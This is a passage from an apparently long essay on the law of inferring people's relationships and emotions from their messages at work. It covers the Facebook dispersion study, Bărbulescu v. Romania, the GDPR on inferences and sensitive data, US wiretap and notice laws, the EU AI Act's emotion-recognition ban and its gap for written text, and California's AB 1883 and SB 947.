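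Suppose Dana's partner, Sam, knows two of her colleagues, her sister and an old school friend. These four mutual friends form six pairs. The colleagues know each other, so that pair doesn't count. If the people in the other five pairs don't know each other and share no other friends in Dana's network, Sam's dispersion is 5. Martin shares ten friends with Dana, but they are all colleagues who know one another, so his dispersion is 0. Sam is therefore the better guess for Dana's partner, even though Martin shares more friends with her.

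Dividing dispersion by the number of mutual friends identified the right partner 48.0% of the time. A refined version that gives more weight to high-scoring mutual friends reached 50.6%. A random guess would be right at most 2% of the time, because every user had at least 50 friends.

| Method | All users | Married | "In a relationship" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most mutual friends | 24.7% | 32.1% | 13.2% |
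| Refined dispersion | 50.6% | 60.7% | 34.4% |
| Model using only interactions | 56.0% | 52.6% | 60.5% |
| Model using interactions and network | 70.5% | 71.6% | 68.2% |

The interactions included the number of messages between two people, visits to each other's profiles and photos of them together. None of the methods required reading messages. Encryption would hide the content of a couple's messages but not who their friends are or, in most systems, how often they write to each other.

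The network was much worse at showing whether someone had a partner at all. It separated single people from the rest with 61.6% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for always guessing that the person was in a relationship. Couples with low dispersion were more likely to change from "in a relationship" to "single" within 60 days.

The researchers used the data anonymously and reported only aggregate results, but Facebook could apply the same calculation to one person. The method would probably fail for many secret affairs, because a secret lover is unlikely to know the user's sister and colleagues. The risk is greater for couples who are open with their friends but don't announce their relationship online. Among men who listed themselves as "in a relationship", refined dispersion found the partner 45.0% of the time when the partner was a man, compared with 36.9% for all partners. His friends' connections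 could therefore expose a gay man who leaves his relationship status blank, even if neither he nor his partner has written about the relationship.

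## The law on reading private messages: Bărbulescu v. Romania and workplace monitoring rules

Most law on private messages governs who may read them and under what conditions. In Europe, employers must take account of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that protects private life and correspondence in 46 countries, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In the United States, the main limits are a federal wiretapping statute and a few state laws that require notice.

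### A dismissal in Bucharest

In the leading European case, the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), Bogdan Bărbulescu was a sales engineer at a private company in Bucharest who had opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. Company rules banned personal use of its computers but did not mention monitoring. In July 2007 the company told staff in a notice that it had dismissed a colleague, partly for private use of the internet, the telephone and the photocopier, and warned: "Your misconduct will be carefully monitored and punished!" Bărbulescu signed the notice at some point between 3 and 13 July, and the company was recording his messages in real time from 5 July.

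On 13 July at 4.30 p.m. the company showed him charts of his internet use and asked him to explain. He said he had used Messenger only for work. Fifty minutes later the company showed him a 45-page transcript of his messages with his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate. Five had come from his personal account. The company dismissed him on 1 August.

The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. The first court reasoned that because Bărbulescu had denied any personal use, reading the messages was the only way to check. The appeal court listed the principles of EU data protection law, including necessity and proportionality, and still found for the employer. In January 2016 a Chamber in Strasbourg held by six votes to one that Romania had not violated his rights. The Grand Chamber reversed this in September 2017 by eleven votes to six.

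### Why the Court found a violation

The Grand Chamber accepted that an employer may restrict personal use of its computers, but held that its instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". Because Bărbulescu's employer was a private company, the Court examined whether Romania had protected him from it.

The Court found that the Romanian judges had failed to examine most of the relevant questions. They did not establish whether Bărbulescu had been warned before the recording started, or whether he knew that the company might read the messages themselves. They also did not consider whether the company could have achieved its aim by less intrusive means, or that dismissal was the harshest penalty available. The first court had mentioned risks to IT systems and trade secrets, but the Grand Chamber called these theoretical because nobody had suggested that Bărbulescu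 had exposed the company to any of them.

The European Court of Human Rights' question-and-answer sheet, *Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), explains that the ruling still allows employers to monitor communications and dismiss people for private internet use, provided there are adequate safeguards. Bărbulescu had asked for about €260,000 for lost wages and distress, but received €1,365 for costs.

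The six dissenting judges objected that the majority had looked only at the employment courts, when Bărbulescu could also have sued under Romania's data protection law or claimed damages. That is a fair point about Romanian law as a whole, but someone dismissed over his messages will naturally start by challenging the dismissal, and his rights would be of little use to him there if the employment judge could ignore them.

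### The Court's factors and software that scores every message

The Grand Chamber listed six factors for national courts to weigh but gave no formula for combining them. It had in mind people reading one man's chats, so applying the factors to scoring software involves some guesswork.

Under the **notice** factor, employers should normally tell employees about monitoring in advance and be clear about its nature. A general warning that email may be monitored probably falls short if a program also estimates how anxious the writer of each message is. The factor covers only employees, so nothing in the list requires anyone to warn a person like Bărbulescu's fiancée, who had written one side of a private conversation.

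**Extent.** Courts should ask whether the employer monitored all messages or only some, for how long, how many people saw the results, and whether it recorded the content or only the flow of communications. Continuous scoring of every message counts against the employer on the first two questions but may count in its favour on the third. An employer would surely argue that a program scanning a million emails intrudes less than a manager reading forty-five pages. This argument has some merit as long as no person sees the results.

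The flow of messages can be as revealing as their content. Agarwal and colleagues inferred the rank of Enron employees better by counting their contacts than others did by analysing their language. The Court has protected such data before, in *Copland v. the United Kingdom*, where a college had monitored an assistant's telephone, email and internet use, including whom she called and for how long. She believed the deputy principal was insinuating that she had a relationship with a colleague. The Court found a violation because no UK law regulated such monitoring at the time.

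Employers need a stronger justification to read the content of messages than to monitor their flow. Given the Court's remarks about theoretical risks, the possibility that some employee might be harassing another seems a weak reason to score everybody. Complaints from a particular department would be a much stronger one.

An employer that wants to know whether its teams are overworked could use less intrusive methods, such as asking them or looking at staffing and overtime. It would have to explain why these were not enough.

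Courts should consider the **consequences** of the monitoring for the employee and whether the employer used the results for its declared aim. An employer that used a wellbeing score in a redundancy decision would fail badly on this factor. Of all the factors, this one bears most directly on conclusions drawn from messages, because it covers what the employer does with information after obtaining it.

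Safeguards should at least prevent the employer from opening the content of messages unless it has warned the employee beforehand. Microsoft Purview's coded names and audit logs might count in the employer's favour, but they do not replace the warning.

Employees must also be able to challenge the monitoring in a court that can examine all these points. Bărbulescu could do so because his employer handed him the transcript, but an employee who misses a promotion because of a score may never learn that the score existed.

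Under these factors, searching a department's messages for threats could well be lawful if the department has a history of threats and employees are told in advance and can challenge the search. Keeping a permanent mood score for every named employee would be very hard to defend.

### What the GDPR adds

The GDPR covers a score inferred from a message as well as the message itself. It applies to any information relating to an identifiable person. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an exam candidate, the EU's highest court held that this includes opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments. A stored estimate that Dana is anxious is therefore personal data about Dana.

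An employer needs a legal basis from a closed list to process personal data, as Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 1 August 2022, C-184/20, Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* notes. Consent is on the list, but the European Data Protection Board doubts that employees can usually give it freely. Its guidelines describe an exception in which a film crew wants to shoot in part of an office. Employees who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere for the day, so they lose nothing by refusing. A similar arrangement is hard to make for email, because an employee who refused to have her mail scored would still appear in her colleagues' mail.

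Employers therefore turn to other bases. One is a legal obligation, which suits a bank whose regulator requires it to supervise its traders' messages. Another is that the processing is necessary for the employment contract, but an employer can pay Dana and give her work without knowing whether she trusts Martin. The remaining basis, and the most flexible, is "legitimate interests". The employer must have a genuine interest, must need the processing to serve it, and must show that the employees' interests do not outweigh it. This test resembles the weighing that the Romanian courts failed to do. Employees can object, and the employer must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

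Under the principle of purpose limitation, an employer that collected data for one purpose may not reuse them for an incompatible one. Compatibility depends partly on the link between the two purposes, the setting in which people supplied the data and the possible consequences for them. Suppose a company scans email for malware and later uses the same system to measure morale. Employees expect the malware scan and benefit from it, but few would expect it to lead to a mood score, so the company would struggle to argue that the two purposes are compatible.

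The employer must also carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment describes the processing, tests whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures to address them. EU regulators' guidance lists warning signs, including scoring people, systematic monitoring and data about people in a weak position, such as employees. Processing that shows two of these signs usually needs an assessment, and software that scores all staff mail shows at least three. A serious assessment would need the software's error rates, which Microsoft's overview of Purview does not give. The employer writes the assessment itself, does not normally have to publish it, and must consult the regulator only if it cannot bring a high risk down.

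Employees can ask for a copy of their data, which should include scores and labels. This right is harder to apply to inferences about relationships. "Martin is losing patience with Dana" is about both of them, and under the GDPR one person's copy must not harm the rights of others. Giving Dana the sentence would also give her a guess about Martin's feelings, but she can't dispute it if the company withholds it. She also has a right to have inaccurate data corrected, but it isn't obvious how anyone would disprove a label such as "anxious".

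### What regulators have punished

In December 2022 Italy's data protection authority fined the Lazio Region €100,000 over the email of staff in its legal office. The region suspected a leak and had examined metadata, including senders, recipients, times and subject lines, which it kept for 180 days. In guidance issued in 2024, the authority said that employers should normally keep such logs for no more than 21 days. Research on metadata suggests that this level of caution is about right.

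In October 2020 the Hamburg authority imposed the larger fine, €35.3 million, on the clothing retailer H&M for keeping notes on the private lives of several hundred employees at a service centre in Nuremberg. Managers had learned about illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs from conversations rather than email, including talks after sick leave. Up to 50 managers could read some of the notes, which the company combined with performance data to build profiles for employment decisions. The employees had told their managers many of these things themselves, but they had not agreed to a permanent file. It is hard to see why a file that software compiled from their emails would be more acceptable.

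Neither employer had used a program to infer feelings. The EU's AI Act separately bans some emotion recognition at work.

### When a deduction counts as sensitive data

The GDPR gives stronger protection to some data, including data on health, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation. In case C-184/20, the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether this protection covers data from which someone could deduce such a trait.

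The case came from Lithuania, where an anti-corruption law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published most of the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. The name of a man's male partner reveals the sexual orientation of both men, even though a name is not sensitive in itself.

The argument for a narrow reading was that the GDPR restricts data "revealing" political opinions or union membership, but data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation, and that "concerning" suggests a more direct link. The Court rejected this distinction in August 2022 because the regulation's own definition of health data uses the word "reveal", and because a narrow reading would defeat the purpose of the extra protection. Data that can disclose sexual orientation through "comparison or deduction" therefore count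 as sensitive. The Court was also troubled that publication exposed partners and relatives who held no public office, which is the kind of problem Barocas and Levy describe.

Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* explains that anyone processing such data needs a lawful basis under two articles of the GDPR, the general one and the one on sensitive data. Legitimate interests appear only in the general one, so employers cannot rely on them alone. The exceptions for sensitive data include explicit consent, duties under employment law, legal claims and occupational medicine, but a morale dashboard does not fit comfortably within any of these.

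An inference that a manager is sleeping with a subordinate would almost certainly qualify, because it concerns the sex life of both, and their names may also reveal their sexual orientation. A flag reading "romance: 95%" on messages between two named people probably qualifies too, even though most such flags could be wrong. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the same court held that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. That seems right, because a false record of an affair can be as damaging as a true one.

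Depression is a health matter, so the label "probably depressed" would qualify as well. "Stressed" and "disengaged" are harder to classify. An employer could argue that everyone is stressed sometimes and one anxious email has nothing to do with health, but a year of falling mood scores combined with absence records could reveal a good deal about a person's mental health. The Court noted in the Lithuanian case that combining data can produce a particularly detailed picture. Rank, trust and ordinary conflict are not on the list, so most of the relationships that Choi and colleagues' classifiers are designed to detect get only the GDPR's general protection.

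An obvious objection to the 2023 ruling is that it covers too much. Mondaq's *Time to rethink your sensitive data processing* notes that, if the ruling's logic is followed through, almost any information could reveal something sensitive, and that European regulators had already disagreed about whether using a dating app reveals a person's sexuality. Any company's mail server holds messages like Martin's remark about "another scan". Because the ruling treats the company's intention as irrelevant, it is difficult to argue that such messages become sensitive only when someone sets software to look for illness.

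### The United States: a wiretap law with wide exceptions

The U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023) makes it a federal crime to intentionally intercept an electronic communication, punishable by up to five years in prison. Employers rely on three ways around this broad prohibition.

The simplest exception is consent. Outside law enforcement, interception is lawful if one party has agreed beforehand, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or another legal wrong. So if Dana accepts a monitoring policy when she joins, federal law lets her employer intercept her exchanges with customers, former colleagues and her sister, even though none of them agreed. This is nearly the opposite of the idea that one person cannot waive another's interest in a shared conversation. Some states, including California, have stricter rules.

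Another exception lets a communication service provider's staff intercept messages when this is a necessary part of running the service or protecting the provider's rights or property. An employer with its own mail system can plausibly use this exception to look for malware or stolen files. It would be much harder for the employer to argue that measuring a team's mood is necessary to deliver its email.

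The business-use exception comes from the definition of an intercepting device, which excludes telephone equipment used in the ordinary course of business. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy* (2012), an employer relying on it needs a legitimate business reason and must monitor routinely, and in some parts of the country must also notify employees. Regular monitoring therefore helps an employer qualify for the exception, although the European Court of Human Rights counts monitoring everyone all the time against the employer.

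Much workplace software may escape the interception rules because it analyses messages that have already arrived. The Congressional Research Service found little agreement among courts on when an interception occurs, particularly on whether it must happen during transmission. A separate statute covers stored messages, but it exempts conduct authorised by the service provider, which at work is often the employer.

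Employees have had little success with general privacy claims either. In 1993 a California appeals court ruled that Nissan could read its employees' emails and dismiss them for personal messages, because they had no reasonable expectation of privacy. The Grand Chamber, by contrast, left open whether Bărbulescu had such an expectation but still protected him.

### What a notice must contain

A few US states require employers to give notice of monitoring. New York's rule is in the New York State Senate's *Employers engaged in electronic monitoring; prior notice required* (2022), and Delaware's is in the Delaware Code's *Employment Practices*. Connecticut has had such a law since 1998 and rewrote it this year in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning the Electronic Surveillance of Employees* (2026). Maine's new law took effect on 29 July, according to Bernstein Shur's *Maine enacts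 law to protect workers from employer surveillance*. The Maine Department of Labor's *Maine Employer Surveillance* (2026) summarises the duties it imposes.

| State | How the employer gives notice | What the notice must cover | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | In writing on hiring, with the employee's acknowledgment, and on a posted notice | That telephone, email and internet use may be monitored at any time | Up to $500, then $1,000, then $3,000 |
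| Connecticut, from 1 October 2026 | On a posted notice, plus a plain-language statement for new employees | The types of monitoring and where on the premises it may happen | Up to $500, then $1,000, then $3,000 |
| Delaware | Every day the employee uses the employer's email or internet, or once with an acknowledgment | The monitoring policy or activity | $100 per violation |
| Maine | In advance, at job interviews and once a year | That the employer uses surveillance | $100 to $500 per violation |

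None of the four requires an employer to mention inference. In New York, an employer need only tell staff that it may monitor their calls, email and internet use at any time and by any legal method. The University of San Francisco's *New York State Notice of Electronic Monitoring of Employees* is essentially that sentence from the statute. An employee who has signed it knows that their messages may be monitored, but not whether software is scanning them for viruses, insults or signs of depression. A sample notice from the Connecticut Department of Labor, written before this year's change, is a list of devices such as "Telephone", "Computer" and "Radio", so an employer that scores the mood of every email could presumably complete it by ticking only "Computer".

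Connecticut's new requirement to name locations makes sense for cameras but does little about software that scores chats on a distant server. The law also defines monitoring as collecting information on the employer's premises, which may leave out people who work from home. It allows monitoring without notice if an employer has reasonable grounds to believe that employees are breaking the law or creating a hostile workplace, and if monitoring may produce evidence. This exception is sensible for investigating a suspected bully, but it does not permit secretly scoring everyone to find one, because the employer must have reasonable grounds before monitoring begins.

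New York and Delaware exempt systems that manage the type or volume of email solely to maintain or protect the computer system, without targeting an individual. This exemption covers spam filters but not mood scores.

Lawyers are advising some caution about newer tools. Workplace Privacy Report's *Deadline Imminent for Connecticut's Expanded Electronic Monitoring Law* (2026) suggests that AI note-takers, chatbots and performance management platforms may require employers to revisit their notices. Green reports that whether a tool for analysing Slack triggers the state laws depends on what it collects. This is the laws' weak point, because a company that already holds the messages can argue that the new tool only analyses them and collects nothing.

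### Messages lawfully held

Suppose a US company archives all its email in case of lawsuits, and every employee has signed a notice. Five years later, it buys a language model and uses it to infer which employees distrust their managers, who is close to whom, and who is likely to leave. The company has probably not intercepted anything new. The federal statute punishes using the contents of a message only when the user knows, or has reason to know, that someone obtained it through an illegal interception, which did not happen here. The old notice still stands because it never mentioned analysis. Unless another law applies, such as one against discrimination or one of the pending bills on automated decisions, the company may draw more or less any conclusions it likes from the archive.

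This is close to a legal version of Mainz's Inference Principle, under which anyone who legitimately holds the premises may draw the conclusion. The statute dates from 1968, and Congress extended it to email in 1986. At that time, a person had to read an intercepted message to draw conclusions from it, so controlling access to messages also controlled most of what could be inferred from them.

In the EU, the same project would be a new use of personal data. The company would need a legal basis, a purpose compatible with the one the data was collected for and, very likely, an impact assessment. It would also have to tell employees what it was doing. If the model labelled anyone as ill or as having an affair, the stricter rules on sensitive data would apply.

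Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that European data protection law gives people far less control over inferences than over the data they supply. They propose a "right to reasonable inferences", which would require a company to justify a high-risk inference beforehand by showing that the data are an acceptable basis for it, that it is relevant to the decision and that the method is reliable. A company that wanted to label an employee "distrusts her manager", for example, would have to produce evidence that its model can distinguish distrust from bad temper. At present, an employee in Paris or Milan can demand to see that label and dispute the employer's right to hold it, but she will find it harder to make the employer prove that her emails reasonably supported it.

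## The law on inferring emotions: the EU AI Act and its exclusion of written text

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the GDPR, an employer can argue that its interest in an inference outweighs the employee's interests, but that argument can't exempt a system from the AI Act's ban.

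The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, as Marassi explains in *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025). It binds the companies that sell such systems and the employers that use them. National authorities can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual global turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. For large companies the higher figure is the limit, so a company with a turnover of €1 billion could face a fine of up to €70 million.

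### What the ban covers

Two days after the ban took effect, the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved a draft of its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. Under the guidelines, "workplace" includes virtual spaces, and the ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees.

The term "emotions" is also broad, and a vendor can't escape the ban by calling anger an "angry attitude". Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, so an airline may use AI to detect that a pilot is tired. A broadcaster may also use software to count how often its newsreaders smile, but using those smiles to infer that a newsreader is happy counts as inferring an emotion.

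The ban applies even if the employer means well, so it covers a system that follows the emotional tone of video meetings to prevent conflict within a team. A call centre may not use webcams and voice analysis to track its employees' anger, although it may track its customers' anger. It may also use such a system to train an employee, as long as human resources staff don't see the results and the results can't affect the employee's position.

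The European Commission reads the two exceptions narrowly. The medical exception covers therapeutic uses of certified medical devices, but not software that looks for burnout or depression among staff. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not property. An employer could therefore measure the stress of someone who operates dangerous machinery, but couldn't use the data to judge that person's work. General stress monitoring falls under the ban, which would probably rule out a wellbeing app like the imaginary Amellio if it inferred stress from its wearable sensor.

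### How written text ended up outside the ban

Read alone, Article 5(1)(f) would cover a program that scans an employee's email and labels her angry, because it does not mention biometric data. The restriction to biometric data comes from Article 3(39), which defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data that a technical process extracts from a person's body or physical behaviour.

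The ban uses the phrase "AI systems to infer emotions" instead of that defined term, but the European Commission applies the definition to the ban so that its scope is similar to that of the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. On this reading, the ban covers a system that infers emotions from the way someone types, because typing rhythm is physical behaviour, but not one that infers them from written text.

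The Commission's example of text analysis is a program that identifies the style or tone of an article, which is far less intrusive than scoring employees' email. But the Commission excludes such analysis because text is not biometric data, and that reason applies equally to email.

The guidelines are not binding, so a court could still give Article 5(1)(f) its wider literal meaning. But a court would probably not approve a large fine for something the Commission had described as permitted.

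The definition of biometric data is also unsettled. The Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Red Lines under EU AI Act* that the GDPR counts data as biometric only if they can identify a person uniquely, while the AI Act omits this condition. The Commission follows the AI Act's definition, but according to one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), the term should be read in the light of the GDPR. If a court added the condition, some tools that analyse voices or typing could escape the ban too.

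### One complaint, three ways

Suppose Martin sends the Harlow figures back to Dana again, and she replies that she has done them three times and nobody has told her what was wrong.

If she says this on a video call and software infers from the pitch and volume of her voice that she is angry, the ban applies.

If she types it in a chat, a program could measure how long she holds each key and how quickly she moves to the next. It could compare this with her usual rhythm and report that she is angry. The ban applies here too, even if the program never records which keys she pressed.

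In the third version, a language model reads Dana's sentence and puts the label "angry" on Martin's dashboard. Under the Commission's interpretation, the ban does not apply. The complaint, the label and the manager who sees it are the same as in the other two versions, and the label could do Dana the same harm. The language model may also reveal more than the other two programs, because it can report what she is angry about.

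An employer can turn the first version into the third by having software transcribe the call and a language model read only the transcript. The characteristics of Dana's voice then play no part in the result, so the ban probably doesn't apply, though the guidelines don't discuss this case. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers a system built mainly to transcribe meetings that can also infer emotions.

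### Whether the reasons for the ban apply to text

Recital 44 of the AI Act expresses "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of systems that infer emotions. The best evidence for these concerns comes from research on faces. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024) cites a review of more than 1,000 studies. The review found that people don't reliably show the same emotion with the same facial movements, that no set of movements is unique to one emotion, and that context and culture make a large difference.

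Software can also misjudge voices. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) describes Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for a Californian health provider. Her hoarse voice has caused her trouble with technology that scores her empathy.

The scientific objection also applies to text, though less strongly when people write openly about their feelings. A hoarse voice can't lower a score based on text, and if Dana writes that she is furious, her words are much better evidence than a frown. But few people write that to their manager, and the evidence is weaker when they hold back. In tests by Lv and colleagues, models often missed hidden emotions, and GPT-5 missed them more often in English than in Chinese.

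Recital 44 also describes these systems as intrusive, and the guidelines link this to privacy, dignity and freedom of thought. The campaign group Oakland Privacy, which supported a Californian bill on the subject, argued that biometric surveillance imposes on an employee's "bodily autonomy". This argument has some merit, because people can hardly control their pulse or a tremor in their voice, whereas they can choose their words.

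That control is limited, however, because people are bad at judging what a model could infer from a text, as Wang and Feamster found. An employer may also have ten years of someone's email, whereas a webcam records only what happens after it is installed. As for freedom of thought, an email to a trusted colleague probably reveals more of what a person thinks than their face does in a meeting.

The Act limits its ban on inferring emotions to work and education because employers and schools have power over the people they monitor. The same reason applies to text, since an employee cannot refuse to write emails any more than she can refuse to appear on a video call.

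Better software would also weaken the scientific objection but strengthen the privacy one. If a model could infer from Dana's emails exactly how she felt, nobody could call it unreliable, but the intrusion would be worse.

The better defence of excluding written text is practical. Almost all office software handles text, and a ban on inferring emotions from it could cover a writing assistant that warns users when their drafts sound angry. But legislators could exempt tools that show their results only to the writer. The Commission already makes a similar allowance for emotion recognition used for training people, so excluding all text doesn't seem necessary.

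### Who wanted a wider ban, and who defends the tools

EPIC sent its comments to the Dutch data protection authority, which had asked how it should interpret the ban. EPIC wanted emotion recognition banned in all settings. For workplaces and schools, it asked the authority to allow no exceptions, even for medicine or safety. EPIC lists text among the data these systems use, and mentions methods that look for key words or analyse a message as a whole, so the general ban it wanted would cover sentiment analysis of email.

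EPIC's scientific argument is about faces, eye movements and voices, so it does little to show that text analysis fails. Its argument about power applies better to text. An employer could use negative-emotion scores to find dissatisfied workers, some of whom may be organising a union, and then cite the scores as a neutral reason for dismissing them. EPIC also expects workers to put effort into displaying whatever emotions the system rewards. For example, someone who knows that software scores their messages might add a cheerful sentence to each one.

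The EU's own data protection bodies had also wanted a broader rule, not limited to work and education. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, they called the use of AI to infer a person's emotions "highly undesirable" and said the law should prohibit it, with exceptions for purposes such as health and research.

Employers' groups have defended workplace tools most fully in California. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026), an analysis of a workplace surveillance bill, sets out their objections to an early version. A business coalition wanted to keep tools that detect shouting or calls for help and tools that flag inappropriate behaviour towards customers. It also said that company email already passes through security programs and is stored on servers for record-keeping. Local governments feared that a court might treat Teams or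 Slack as a surveillance tool.

These are good reasons to let employers store mail and scan it for threats, but they don't explain why an employer needs to estimate what the writer feels. Software can often flag an abusive message from its content, without inferring the sender's emotions.

### Vendors and the definition

Vendors sell many products that analyse text. The same committee analysis quotes an article about Teramind, a monitoring platform that has more than 10,000 client companies and lets them set thresholds for alerts about "toxic communication tone or language". California's union federation told the committee that Perceptyx, which analyses employee surveys and digital focus groups, had claimed it could create a "union vulnerability index" showing which groups of workers were most likely to unionise.

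Retorio, which sells AI coaching for customer service staff, says the AI Act doesn't apply to it because its software only checks facial expressions, according to EPIC. EPIC objects that the software also suggests what emotions other people might read into those expressions. A company that analyses only text doesn't need this argument, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition excludes written text.

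It is harder to show that the ban has pushed vendors towards text. It may simply not have covered a business that was already growing. Aware was scoring sentiment in Slack and Teams before the ban applied, and the newer tools for finding bullying managers depend on language models that have improved for other reasons.

### What still applies to text in the EU

Systems that the AI Act does not ban may still be "high-risk", a category with detailed duties. Emotion recognition outside work and education is high-risk, but only if it uses biometric data. Text tools can still be high-risk, because Annex III of the Act also lists AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or to make decisions about promotion and dismissal. This entry applies whatever kind of data the AI uses.

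A program that scores each employee's messages for appraisals would almost certainly qualify. A tool that reports only a team's average mood is a harder case, because its vendor could argue that it doesn't evaluate individuals.

The vendor of a high-risk system must assess its risks, test it and state its accuracy in the instructions. These instructions would give employers some of the figures missing from Microsoft's overview of Purview. The employer must assign trained people to oversee the system and tell the affected workers and their representatives before using it at work. The employer must also tell workers when the system helps to make decisions about them.

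None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The National Law Review reports that the new date for AI used in employment is 2 December 2027. Until then, an employer that scores its staff's email has no duty under these provisions to tell them, although the GDPR's duties to inform people still apply.

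The Omnibus left the ban on inferring emotions in place and added two more, which took effect on 2 December 2026. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* says they cover AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Neither affects the analysis of messages.

An EU directive on platform work, which applies from December 2026, gives stronger protection to people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. It bars platforms from using automated monitoring to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, or about private conversations, and it has no exception for text. EU countries may also give other workers more protection than the AI Act does, so any country could ban scoring emotions in employees' email.

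Data protection authorities can act without such a law. In 2022 the Hungarian authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to analyse emotions in recorded calls, and ordered it to stop. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the authority treated the results as ordinary personal data and did not rely on their being biometric. It also required the bank to weigh interests separately for employees because of their subordinate position. The same reasoning could apply to emotions inferred from email.

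### California's ban on inferring emotional states

California has passed a law, AB 1883, that seems to cover text. It bars employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict an individual's emotional state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* (2026).

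The full text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), defines a surveillance tool as any system that collects employees' data, communications, biometrics or behaviour, among other things, by means other than a person's direct observation. The ban on inferring emotional states is not limited to biometric data, so the law as worded would cover all three versions of Dana's complaint.

The law also bans employers from collecting "neural data", which it defines as measurements of the nervous system, excluding anything inferred from other sources. This definition supports this reading, because the legislators evidently knew how to limit a rule by the source of the data but did not do so for emotions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also noted that amendments had moved the bill from bans on particular technologies towards "largely technology neutral language".

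An employer could reply that the bill's supporters were mostly thinking of bodily signals. The union federation described emotion recognition as using facial expression, heart rate or tone of voice, and Oakland Privacy called the bill a ban on four kinds of biometric surveillance. No court has yet had to choose between these readings.

Even if the law covers text, an employer could still argue, as under the notice laws, that its language model collects nothing. But a judge might well treat the model and the mail archive as one system.

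The law also states that it does not prohibit using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety". The April version allowed this only if the tool did not infer emotional states. The final wording is less clear, so an employer could try to justify scoring everyone's anger as a way of preventing violence.

A vendor could also relabel its product, for example by calling messages "toxic" instead of calling their writers "angry". A filter for abusive messages would probably still be allowed, because it describes the message rather than the writer, but a mood score for each named employee probably would not.

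The maximum penalty is $500 per violation, so the total depends heavily on how the authorities count violations. If scoring 2,000 employees is one violation, the penalty is trivial. If each employee counts separately, it could reach $1 million, and if every scored message counts, it would be far higher.

### The "No Robo Bosses" bills and Congress

AB 1883 limits what employers may infer. California's better-known "No Robo Bosses" bills mainly limit what employers may do with the results.

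The first, SB 7, would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. It would also have barred employers from using them to infer a worker's religion or other protected characteristics, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). That ban would apparently have covered inferences from messages, but not those about mood.

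Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025. HR Dive reports that he shared its author's concern but considered the bill's restrictions too broad and objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses using "even the most innocuous tools".

The second bill, SB 947, became law on 30 September 2026 (California Federation of Labor Unions, 2026) and takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), it keeps the ban on relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer must notify the worker and, on request, describe the data it used.

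SB 947 applies whether the data come from email or a camera, but it doesn't stop an employer from inferring that Dana is disengaged. It only requires someone to check before the employer dismisses her mainly on that basis. The check may achieve little if that person reads the same emails with that label already in mind.

The earlier version that the state Senate approved would have prohibited automated systems that use workers' personal information to predict what they will do, according to *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The final law is narrower. It forbids employers from using a system to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then taking adverse action against them for it. An employer that used chat messages to guess who would join a union and then dismissed those workers would break this rule, but an employer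 that kept the guess without acting on it might not.

AB 1883 lost a similar provision. In May, the California Assembly's *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026) still described a ban on inferring whether workers were engaging in legally protected activity. The final law has no such ban, so it protects workers against inferences about their emotional states but not about their plans to organise.

The Stop Spying Bosses Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2023, would have required employers to disclose their surveillance of workers and restricted some uses of the data. It lapsed when that Congress ended.

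| Measure | Inference from text | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 7 | Would apparently have barred inferring protected characteristics from messages | Vetoed in October 2025 |
| California SB 947 | Allows it, but limits its use in discipline and dismissal | Signed, takes effect on 1 July 2027 |
| California AB 1883 | Bars inferring emotional states, on its wording | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
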